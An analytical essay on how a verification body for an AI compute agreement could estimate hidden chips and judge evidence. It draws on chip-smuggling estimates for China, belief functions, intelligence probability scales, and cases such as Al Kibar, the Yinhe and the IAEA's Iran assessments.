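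Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because several inputs could be wrong at once. With every input at its low end the result is below 1%, and with every input at its high end it is 99%. Neither extreme is likely, since all five inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the results in between are. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. Estimates of total quantities usually rely on this method.

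### A total: chips smuggled into China

The closest thing to an estimate of undeclared compute is an estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. It is only an analogy, because the smugglers broke an American export control, not a treaty, and China had never promised to declare the chips. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters, which they would presumably stop doing if their own government were hiding chips from inspectors. A verification body would therefore find the estimate's method more useful than its numbers.

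For their April 2026 estimate, Epoch AI's researchers reasoned that every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so they could estimate the total from either end. Diversion evidence, mostly from indictments and press investigations, concerns how chips leave the supply chain. Resale evidence concerns the market in China, including the number of dealers and the size of their orders.

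For diversion, they listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest entry is a college student with six A100s. Two cases, Supermicro with about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with about 111,000, make up nearly 90% of the total. The calculation is roughly

smuggled total = alleged quantity × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

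The researchers discounted allegations in two ways, since some might be false or exaggerated. They assumed that reporting in general is about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. They also gave individual cases their own ranges for the share that reached China, such as half to all of the servers in the Supermicro indictment and none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. This is a good way to combine sources of unequal quality because it keeps the weaker source in the calculation but gives it a lower middle value and a wider range.

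The detection rate is the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found. Epoch AI put it at 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, though a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured this rate for AI chips, so the researchers drew on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier undetected shipments. This is a sensible reason to assume a rate above that of drug seizures, but it is too imprecise to justify choosing 50% over 15%.

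A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed detection rate. The allegations total about 190,000 H100e if each case is counted at the middle of its range. Multiplying by 80% leaves about 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough calculation, from 80% to 10%, gives results from 190,000 to 1.5 million, which covers almost the whole published range.

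A detection rate of 25% also means that every newly confirmed chip adds four chips to the estimated total. This makes sense if investigators are no better at finding smugglers than before. If they have improved, the assumed detection rate should rise along with the number of cases, and the total might not rise at all. If a verification body doubled its staff but kept using the old rate, cheating would appear to double.

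### Counting dealers

Epoch AI estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Its range for 2024, 38 to 150 dealers, came from CNAS and fits the counts journalists made that summer, when The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and The New York Times nearly 100 shops. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 because fewer reports included a count. Sales per dealer, also mostly from CNAS, ranged from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of the 2024 dealer range and the sales range are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives roughly 120,000 chips a year.

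The researchers then raised the upper limit on sales for April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20 and one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. They also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. They think dealers probably handle about 82% of the chips, with a range from 57% to 96%.

Epoch AI also had to decide how far dealers' sales rise and fall together. Drawing each dealer's sales separately would make the total look far too certain, because high and low values would largely cancel out across 75 dealers, while drawing one figure for every dealer would make it look too uncertain. Epoch AI applied one market-wide change to all the dealers, then let each vary around it. A simulation of hidden data centres would need something similar, because one ministry might use the same precautions at all its sites.

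### What averaging does to the range

The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e. In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI averaged one value for diversion and one for resale, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The last two rows of the table show approximate results of combining the two estimates in other ways, recalculated from Epoch AI's published figures.

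| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's average of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| One side, picked at random in each run | 610,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| Both sides as independent measurements, joined by Bayes' rule | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |

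The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for resale, but only five and a half times for the average. An average is extreme only if both values are, which seldom happens when the computer draws them separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, although diversion has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that pull the averages up.

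The narrowing is justified only if the two estimates have different errors, and they share several. Five of the twelve cases on the diversion list are also on the resale list. Both estimates depend heavily on the same few newspapers and on similar guesses about how many of the chips were Blackwells. If a Chinese agency bought chips through its own front companies and no reporter heard of it, both figures would be too low. Picking one estimate at random suits a researcher who thinks one of the two models may be wrong. The resulting interval, 190,000 to 1.9 million, is safer to quote. The medians hardly differ, so the choice of method matters mainly to someone planning for the worst case.

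How the estimates are combined also affects one of Epoch AI's firmest claims, that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000. The averaged result supports this, with only about a 5% chance of a lower total, but the diversion estimate alone puts that chance at about 20%.

New evidence since April could raise or lower the estimate. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. Removing Megaspeed would lower the rough calculation from 610,000 to about 435,000. But Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found there, and Grunewald notes that two of the eight data-centre operators it claimed to have visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. He also cites a report in The Information, from two people who know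 Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list. Nobody outside the case knows how many of those chips the list already includes, so a careful analyst would widen the range before moving the median.

### Why the other estimates agree

Epoch AI found its result fairly close to two others. CNAS had estimated in 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, put the total for both years at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million.

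This agreement is weak confirmation. Almost a third of Zakaria's total is the CNAS figure for 2024, which he used unchanged, and he modelled 2025 with a similar simulation. Epoch AI describes its resale model as strongly inspired by CNAS, and took the number of dealers and most of the sales figures from CNAS. Zakaria and Epoch AI also both used the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report on smuggling during the H20 ban. (Epoch AI dates Zakaria's estimate to April 2025, but the estimate discusses the Supermicro charges of March 2026.) If CNAS overestimated the number of dealers, all three totals would be too high. Only Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is largely separate from CNAS's work.

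The estimates also change easily. News of the Supermicro case raised Zakaria's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. He treated the 140,000 chips from CNAS as 140,000 H100e, while Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e because CNAS had assumed that many of the chips were older A100s. CNAS (2023) had expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, but its median for the following year was well above that range.

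The researchers all acknowledge the limits of their estimates. CNAS describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases, not a sum of confirmed ones. Zakaria writes that his results are "most definitely not to be taken as gospel". Epoch AI says it can't confidently choose between detection rates of 10% and 80% on the available evidence. It also warns that most of the allegations have not been proved in court, and that its estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That omission could be large under a treaty that assigned rented compute to the customer's state, because Zakaria's median for remote access is about a million H100e, more than twice his figure for smuggling.

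### Checks that would tell more

A check on an estimate is worth more if it uses different evidence. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, estimated China's compute from what its companies would need to train and run their models. Zakaria had added up the chips from every source. The two worked separately, compared notes only after they had finished, and both reached roughly 2.8 million H100e.

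That does support the total, but it hardly tests the smuggling figure. Zakaria's total would fall to about 2.4 million if smuggling were zero and rise to about 3.3 million if it were double his estimate. Both values are well inside his interval for the total, 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Customs records bear more directly on smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since two countries often record the same shipment under different product codes, values or countries of origin. At the Supermicro prices on Epoch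 AI's list, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. These could be the same chips that appear in the indictments and press reports, so adding them to the total would risk counting them twice. The trade data is better used to check whether the reported cases are true.

A verification body might be able to measure its detection rate instead of assuming it. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two lists of violations:

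estimated total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both

Suppose imagery analysts find 20 undeclared sites, tips lead inspectors to 15, and 5 sites are on both lists. The estimated total is 60, of which the body has found 30, so its detection rate is 50%. The method requires the two lists to be independent. If large sites are easier to find by either route, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out any site that neither route could find. Epoch AI couldn't have used this method on smuggled chips, because it doesn't know how far its sources overlap.

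Under a treaty, the body could also subtract the number of chips that states declare from the number that factories have made. This method needs no detection rate, but a small percentage error in the production figure can be large relative to the remainder. A 5% error would be as large as the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Subtraction will therefore work well only if the factories open their records.

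### Belief functions

An analyst using Bayes' rule must divide all their belief between the explanations, even when they know almost nothing. Belief functions let them leave some of it unassigned. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in 1976, so the method is often called Dempster-Shafer theory.

Suppose a broker unknown to the body's staff reports an undeclared site. The staff think there is a 40% chance that he is honest and in a position to know. If he isn't, his report is not evidence either way, so they assign 40% to "undeclared" and leave 60% unassigned. The theory then gives the claim that the site is undeclared a belief of 40%, which counts only the support for it, and a plausibility of 100%, which counts everything that doesn't contradict it.

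To combine two independent sources, the analyst multiplies their figures. If an engineer independently reports the same site and the staff give her a 50% chance of knowing, the unassigned part shrinks to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the belief rises to 70%. Now suppose that a customs official provides 60% support for an innocent explanation and leaves 40% unassigned:

| Combination | Product |
|---|---|
| Undeclared (70%) with unassigned (40%) | 28% undeclared |
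| Unassigned (30%) with innocent (60%) | 18% innocent |
| Unassigned (30%) with unassigned (40%) | 12% unassigned |
| Undeclared (70%) with innocent (60%) | 42% conflict |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other figures by the remaining 58%. The result is 48% undeclared, 31% innocent and 21% unassigned, so the belief in an undeclared site is 48% and its plausibility is 69%.

Belief functions work best when a verification body is new and most of its sources are rated F. They distinguish a building nobody has examined, where the range is 0% to 100%, from one with plenty of good but evenly balanced evidence, where the range might be 49% to 51%. An analyst who starts from even odds and uses Bayes' rule would report 50% for both, so a minister couldn't tell that inspecting the unexamined building would teach him more. Belief functions also avoid a dispute over base rates,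 because the body doesn't have to name one for a member state.

But the base rate still matters when the staff leave it out. If they add a base rate of 1% as another source alongside the 70% belief from the broker and the engineer, the rule gives a probability of only about 3%, the same as Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Reading the 70% as the chance that the site is undeclared is therefore a serious mistake. Repeated sources are also still a problem. If the staff count the broker's report twice, the belief it supports rises from 40% to 64%.

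The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns sources that conflict sharply. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made it with an example about two doctors, but it also applies to analysts assessing a building. One analyst might be 99% sure that the building is an AI site and give the remaining 1% to a cryptocurrency mine, while another is 99% sure that it is a cold store and gives the remaining 1% to a mine. The rule then gives the mine 100% because it is the only explanation both analysts allow, even though both thought it very unlikely.

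Defenders of the theory answer that the analysts caused this by ruling out each other's explanation completely. Bayes' rule would give the same result if we treated the analysts' figures as likelihoods and the three explanations as equally probable at the start. The defence is largely right. If each analyst moves 5 percentage points from his preferred explanation to "unassigned", the result is 48% for an AI site, 48% for a cold store and about 1% for a mine, which is reasonable.

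Dempster's rule still removes the conflict from the final figures. In the original example it discards 99.99% of the total, and a reader who sees only "mine: 100%" can't tell that the analysts disagreed. Ulicny and colleagues describe a related problem with Admiralty grades. If an A2 report asserts something and an E5 report denies it, a computer shouldn't conclude that both are true, because anything follows from a contradiction. Ronald Yager's variant of Dempster's rule moves the conflict into the unassigned part. In the example, that would leave almost everything unassigned, which is a fair description of what the body knows.

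A verification body that uses belief functions should report the size of the conflict between sources with every result. If the conflict is large, its staff should find out why before combining the evidence, and first check whether the two analysts were looking at the same building.

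## From an estimate to a formal finding

In the previous section's example, the evidence implied a 54% chance that one building was an undeclared AI site. Somebody must then decide whether to request an inspection, formally find that the state has broken the agreement, or do nothing yet. That decision depends on the probability, on how well founded the estimate is (which analysts call analytic confidence), and on the consequences of a mistake.

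### Probability words

American intelligence analysts who state a probability in words have to choose from a fixed list. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as ICD 203, gives each term a range:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
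| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Researchers showed 924 people sentences containing these words. Readers who hadn't seen the list of official ranges gave figures that matched it only 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after each word raised this to 66%, but a table that readers could open in a separate window made little difference.

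Dhami (2018) points out that such misunderstandings can compound when one report relies on another. Suppose one report states that a building is "likely" to be a data centre, a second that such a data centre is "likely" to use AI chips, and a third that those chips are "likely" to exceed the agreement's limit. If each "likely" means 55%, the chance that all three are true is 17%, which is "very unlikely" on the official scale. If each "likely" means 80%, the chance is 51%, which is a "roughly even chance".

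A verification body should therefore print the probability as a number. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main report series in January 1976. It also used letters to show how far the analyst trusted the sources. The agency later dropped the experiment, but it was right to rate the probability and the evidence behind it on separate scales.

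### Analytic confidence

A single number isn't enough, as the 54% estimate shows. Changing only the base rate, within a range reasonable analysts might defend, moved it anywhere from 10% to 86%. The estimate for another building might stay between 50% and 58% whatever reasonable figures the staff tried. The staff should be much more confident in the second estimate, even though the two probabilities are about the same.

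American agencies usually express confidence as high, moderate or low. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. But the directive never defined the levels, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers. All the agencies gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving the analyst. Analysts seem to have settled on "moderate" for most reports.

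The university's paper also warns that probability and confidence are not fully separable. In its invented example, an analyst writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, then adds that he has low confidence in this judgment. That makes little sense, because evidence weak enough to deserve low confidence can seldom justify a probability above 95%.

A verification body could avoid much of this confusion by reporting the range that reasonable inputs produce, as in "54%, but between 10% and 86% depending on the base rate". The reader would then see how uncertain the estimate is and why.

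### Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American officials explained the following April what they believed it had been. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they had reached four conclusions and graded their confidence in each one separately:

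| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Dozens of photographs taken on the ground, including inside |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High | About ten years of contacts and visits |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising after the strike | Resemblance to the Yongbyon reactor, a suspected cargo shipment, later visits |
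| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no direct sign of a weapons programme |

The photographs were decisive, because in satellite images the finished building was a plain box with no visible cooling, ventilation or large electricity supply. American analysts had to guess what was inside the site at Kumchang-ri, but here they could follow a duct in an indoor photograph to a window and then find the same window in the satellite image.

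The last row confused reporters. One asked whether the Americans had told Israel that they had low confidence the reactor was for weapons. An official replied that the levels described how much evidence there was, not whether the officials were "more or less sure". They did believe that Syria wanted the plutonium for weapons, mainly because they had ruled out other uses. The reactor had no power lines, and they thought it was poorly suited to research. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* noted that the officials were less specific about its unsuitability for research.

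Believing a claim while having low confidence in it is close to the combination that the National Intelligence University called nonsensical. It makes sense only if "low" refers to the direct evidence, which few listeners would have assumed. The officials could have given a probability and explained that they had found no plant to extract the plutonium and no work on a warhead.

The IAEA investigated separately, and its inspectors visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that their samples contained graphite and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said that the building had been for missiles and that the uranium came from Israel's bombs. The agency thought the bombs were an improbable source, given the shape and distribution of the particles. It also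 found that the site's pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps supplied a water-treatment plant, but it connected them to that plant only after the bombing.

The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It gave no percentage, and nothing indicates that it meant the American range of 80–95%. It said it had too little information to assess three other sites that might have been connected to the reactor. The report notes that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible, so the agency has to draw reasonable inferences. The IAEA's board then found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

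The board needed to establish only that the building was a reactor, because Syria had to declare any reactor, whatever it planned to do with the plutonium and whoever helped build it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the building was 95% likely to be a reactor, that North Korea was 80% likely to have helped if it was, and that Syria was 85% likely to want weapons if both were true. A single finding covering all three claims would be only about 65% likely to be correct, even though the one claim needed to show a breach was 95% likely.

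Separate grades also keep strong evidence for one claim from making another look stronger. The indoor photographs were excellent evidence of a reactor but showed nothing about North Korea's motives. Different grades are useful to different readers, and diplomats negotiating with North Korea, for example, cared most about its role. But an opponent can quote the lowest grade as if it applied to every claim. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, avoided this problem by leaving out the confidence levels, but its readers couldn't tell how little direct evidence there was of a weapons programme.

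For AI compute, the body might separately grade the claims that a building contains AI chips, that the chips exceed the limit, that a particular state had to declare them, and that the state is using them to develop a forbidden AI model. If failing to declare the chips is itself a violation of the agreement, the body doesn't need to prove the last claim.

### How probable is probable enough?

Let p be the probability of a violation, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the body acts, it pays F when the state is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't act, it pays M when the state is guilty, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

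act when p > F / (F + M)

A needless inspection is a nuisance, but a missed site could be dangerous. If missing a site is 20 times as harmful as a needless inspection, the body should request an inspection when the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. A wrong accusation does more damage than a needless inspection, and a body that holds back can keep investigating and accuse the state later. If a wrong accusation is four times as harmful as withholding a correct one, the body should accuse a state only when the probability is above 4/5, or 80%. The building with a 54% chance of being an undeclared AI site therefore justifies an inspection but not an accusation.

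In the earlier example of a satellite search, about 105 buildings looked suspicious and five were hidden data centres. Each building therefore had a 1 in 21 chance of being one, which is right at the threshold for an inspection. Inspecting it would be as reasonable as leaving it alone, even though it was about 95% likely to be innocent.

The formula needs adjusting if inspectors might miss the violation. If they detect it with probability d, the inspection prevents only d × M of the expected loss from a hidden site, so the threshold becomes F / (F + d × M). If inspectors would find the chips half the time, the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%.

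Analytic confidence doesn't appear in either formula, but it matters when the body can wait. If an engineer could examine the cooling plant next week and move the estimate from 54% to 20% or 90%, the body should send the engineer before it considers an accusation. If no obtainable evidence would change the estimate much, the body gains little by waiting.

One objection is that the parties will never agree on the harms. A state that expects to be inspected will emphasise the secrets that inspections expose. Daley argues that each additional form of assurance may reveal something strategically valuable, and that better AI tools for analysing evidence will let inspectors infer more about things they weren't looking for. If this risk of exposure raises the harm assigned to a needless inspection from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 5% to 20%.

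A rival may argue that missing a hidden project would be a catastrophe. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with McKeon, 2026) warns against such worst-case thinking. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1%. That is below even a 2% base rate, so the body would have to inspect every state before it had any evidence.

The disagreement matters only when the probability falls between the two sides' thresholds. At 54%, thresholds of 5% and 20% lead to the same decision. The parties could also settle how bad a false accusation would be compared with a missed violation when they write the agreement, before anyone knows which of them the body will suspect. Governments should set the thresholds, because how much risk to accept is a political choice, as it was in the test-ban talks of 1963. The staff should only estimate the probability. If the threshold already allows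 for the fear of a false accusation and the staff also lower their estimate because of it, the body counts the same caution twice.

### The Yinhe

In July 1993 American intelligence indicated that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a State Department analyst, said in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) that officials considered the information "solid gold". Some of his colleagues wondered whether China was setting a trap. The CIA also worried that if the United States raised the matter, China would get rid of the evidence.

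When American diplomats did raise it, China denied that the chemicals were aboard, and in early August it made the dispute public. Tkacik recalled that customs officers in Singapore had found the suspect container listed in the ship's papers but couldn't open it because the containers in the hold were packed too tightly. American officials cited this as evidence against China's denial, but it showed only that the container existed, not what was in it.

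American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe to the Persian Gulf, and Saudi officials eventually led an inspection at the port of Dammam. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that a search of the ship's 600 containers found no trace of either chemical.

Some officials still insisted privately that the chemicals had been on the ship when it left China, and that somebody had unloaded or dumped them on the way. South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light* replied that the US Navy and American satellites had watched the ship closely throughout. Suppose an official was initially 90% sure that the ship had left China with the chemicals, and thought the crew had a 5% chance of removing them unseen. If the search would have found anything still on the ship, then finding nothing should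 have lowered his confidence to 31%. One official still told the Los Angeles Times that "we know" the chemicals were there at the start.

The same official said it hardly mattered whether the ship had carried the chemicals, because other countries would notice that the United States was willing to act. In the formula, this treats the harm from a false alarm as close to zero. China demanded a public apology and $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. China also used the incident to discredit a separate American claim that it had sent missile parts to Pakistan, for which the United States had just imposed sanctions.

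Tkacik said that China had cited the Yinhe incident ever since as a reason to ignore American intelligence. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* later suggested that the incident might have made the United States reluctant to confront China over chemical shipments without conclusive evidence. A false alarm can therefore cause later misses, and F should include them.

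James Lilley, a former American ambassador to China, thought the United States had fallen into a trap. Tkacik said officials never found out whether China had deceived them or the container had simply missed the ship. A state that wanted to discredit a verification body could plant a false tip about itself. The tip would do much less damage if the body could request an inspection as a matter of routine. In 1993 the United States had no agreed procedure for searching the ship, so it could get a search only by pressing its accusation.

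### How the IAEA judges a whole state

The IAEA does have an agreed procedure. It reaches a conclusion about each state every year by comparing all the information it has, instead of judging each facility alone. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that every state with a safeguards agreement has its own evaluation group, made up of specialists from the agency's staff. They use three kinds of information:

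- what the state itself reports, including its accounts of nuclear material
- what the agency learns from inspections, samples and cameras
- everything else, including satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and tips from other states.

The group looks for inconsistencies. For example, it can compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding. It normally asks the state to explain any inconsistency it finds. Senior staff and a committee review the group's report, and the director general then presents the agency's conclusions to its board.

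The agency sets explicit detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20% for declared material, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. But it describes only in general terms the effort it needs to detect undeclared activities across a state. Its conclusions about undeclared activities are therefore the hardest to test, and they are the ones that matter most for hidden compute.

Tips from other states are a very small part of the agency's information, which includes about 700,000 nuclear accounting entries that states send it each year. The agency says some tips have proved accurate and others have lacked credibility. The documents on Iran's past weapons work show why tips cause far more argument than their number would suggest.

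### The Iran documents

Member states gave the IAEA a collection of documents, known as the "alleged studies", that linked work on uranium in Iran with the development of a warhead. In 2011 the agency judged its information on Iran's past weapons work "overall, credible". The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) explains that the agency made this judgement because the information came from many independent sources, including the agency's own work and Iran itself, and was consistent on technical details, people, organisations and dates. Iran denied ever having a coordinated weapons programme, but confirmed much of what the agency had learned about the organisations involved.

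The services that judged Curveball credible were wrong to take reassurance from their agreement, because they were all judging the same man. The IAEA called its sources on Iran independent, but it attributed much of the material only to "Member States", so outsiders couldn't check whether some of those governments had received it from one another. Iran's confirmation was more useful because Iran had no reason to support its accusers.

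In 2015 the agency assessed 12 subjects separately. It concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. It found that the uranium process described in the documents was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. This could suggest a forgery or an early, amateurish project, so it isn't strong evidence for either. The agency also reconsidered a gap of several kilograms of uranium in one laboratory's accounts and decided that it was within the normal uncertainty of the measurements.

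Overall, the IAEA found that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. Iran Watch complained in *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* that the agency had only repeated its 2011 evidence on most of the 12 subjects. That is a fair objection to calling the report "final", but the agency couldn't have done much more without new evidence or fuller answers from Iran.

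### Tips from rivals

Intelligence services can find things that inspectors can't. The IAEA learned about Al Kibar from its member states, and only someone with access to the building could have supplied the photographs of its interior. An AI verification body would have no spies, so it would need intelligence from member states to find a small site that looks ordinary from above.

Other governments object that the help comes from the suspect's rivals. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), several states, especially Russia, have asked since 2012 whether such information biases the IAEA's judgments. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, warned that governments might spread false allegations, or use the agency to check what their own spies had told them. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it hadn't collected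 through its own inspections, and to defend that information before the board. Crisis Group reported that when Iran refused access to two sites, its envoy said the requests relied on information that was neither public nor verifiable.

A rival also chooses what to share and when. The IAEA complained that it hadn't received the information on Al Kibar in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts. Selective sharing can make even a genuine tip misleading. Suppose 2% of innocent buildings have a suspicious feature. If a rival examines 50 innocent buildings, there is a 64% chance that at least one has the feature. If the rival reports only that building, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the country has a hidden site is at most 1.6, but someone who believed the rival had examined a single building might use a ratio of up to 50. The body should therefore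 ask how many places the rival checked as well as how it got the information.

Berdennikov's rule would protect innocent states, but it would also stop many useful tips, because a government won't expose a spy to a board that includes the country he is spying on. As a compromise, the body could use a tip of unknown origin to decide where to inspect, because inspection has the lower threshold of 5%. It would base a formal finding only on evidence that the accused state has been able to see and answer.

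The IAEA's practice of asking the state for an explanation first would also work less well for AI. At Al Kibar, inspectors found uranium particles months after Syria had removed the debris. Chips leave no comparable residue, and the owner of a small site could remove them by lorry within days. For small sites, it would usually be better for the body to inspect at short notice and ask the state to explain the discrepancy afterwards.

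### What AI proposals leave open

The research proposals for AI verification cover how to collect evidence more fully than how to judge it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty provides for short-notice inspections, and Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, but a list of methods doesn't determine how probable a violation must be before anyone acts.

In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. A technical secretariat that they jointly govern compares records of chip use with inventories and other monitoring data. It can then request managed access, a form of inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets. The parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

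Under the proposal, the secretariat requests access "when evidence suggests noncompliance", which could mean a probability of 5% or 80%. Joint control is also a problem, because no threshold will help if either of the two governments can block an inspection of its own sites. The agreement could let the secretariat order inspections on its own authority and require the governments' approval only for a formal finding.

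Panda and McKeon point out that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether civilian nuclear programmes are really civilian. Under arms-control treaties, each party judges whether the others are complying. An agreement between two governments on the second model might produce no formal findings, only each government's own opinion. Other states will probably want a finding from a body that neither government controls before they act on it. Panda and McKeon expect politics to remain a bigger obstacle than technology, as it has been for nuclear weapons.

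An agreement also needs to allow for a result between guilty and innocent. The IAEA made no judgment on the three other Syrian sites. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran wouldn't let inspectors into those facilities. The IAEA therefore reported that it "cannot verify" whether Iran had suspended enrichment, according to the Associated Press. If an AI verification body could only accuse or clear a state, a government that refused every inspection might keep the probability below 80% indefinitely. The agreement could make refusing an inspection a violation, which the body could establish without knowing what was in the building.
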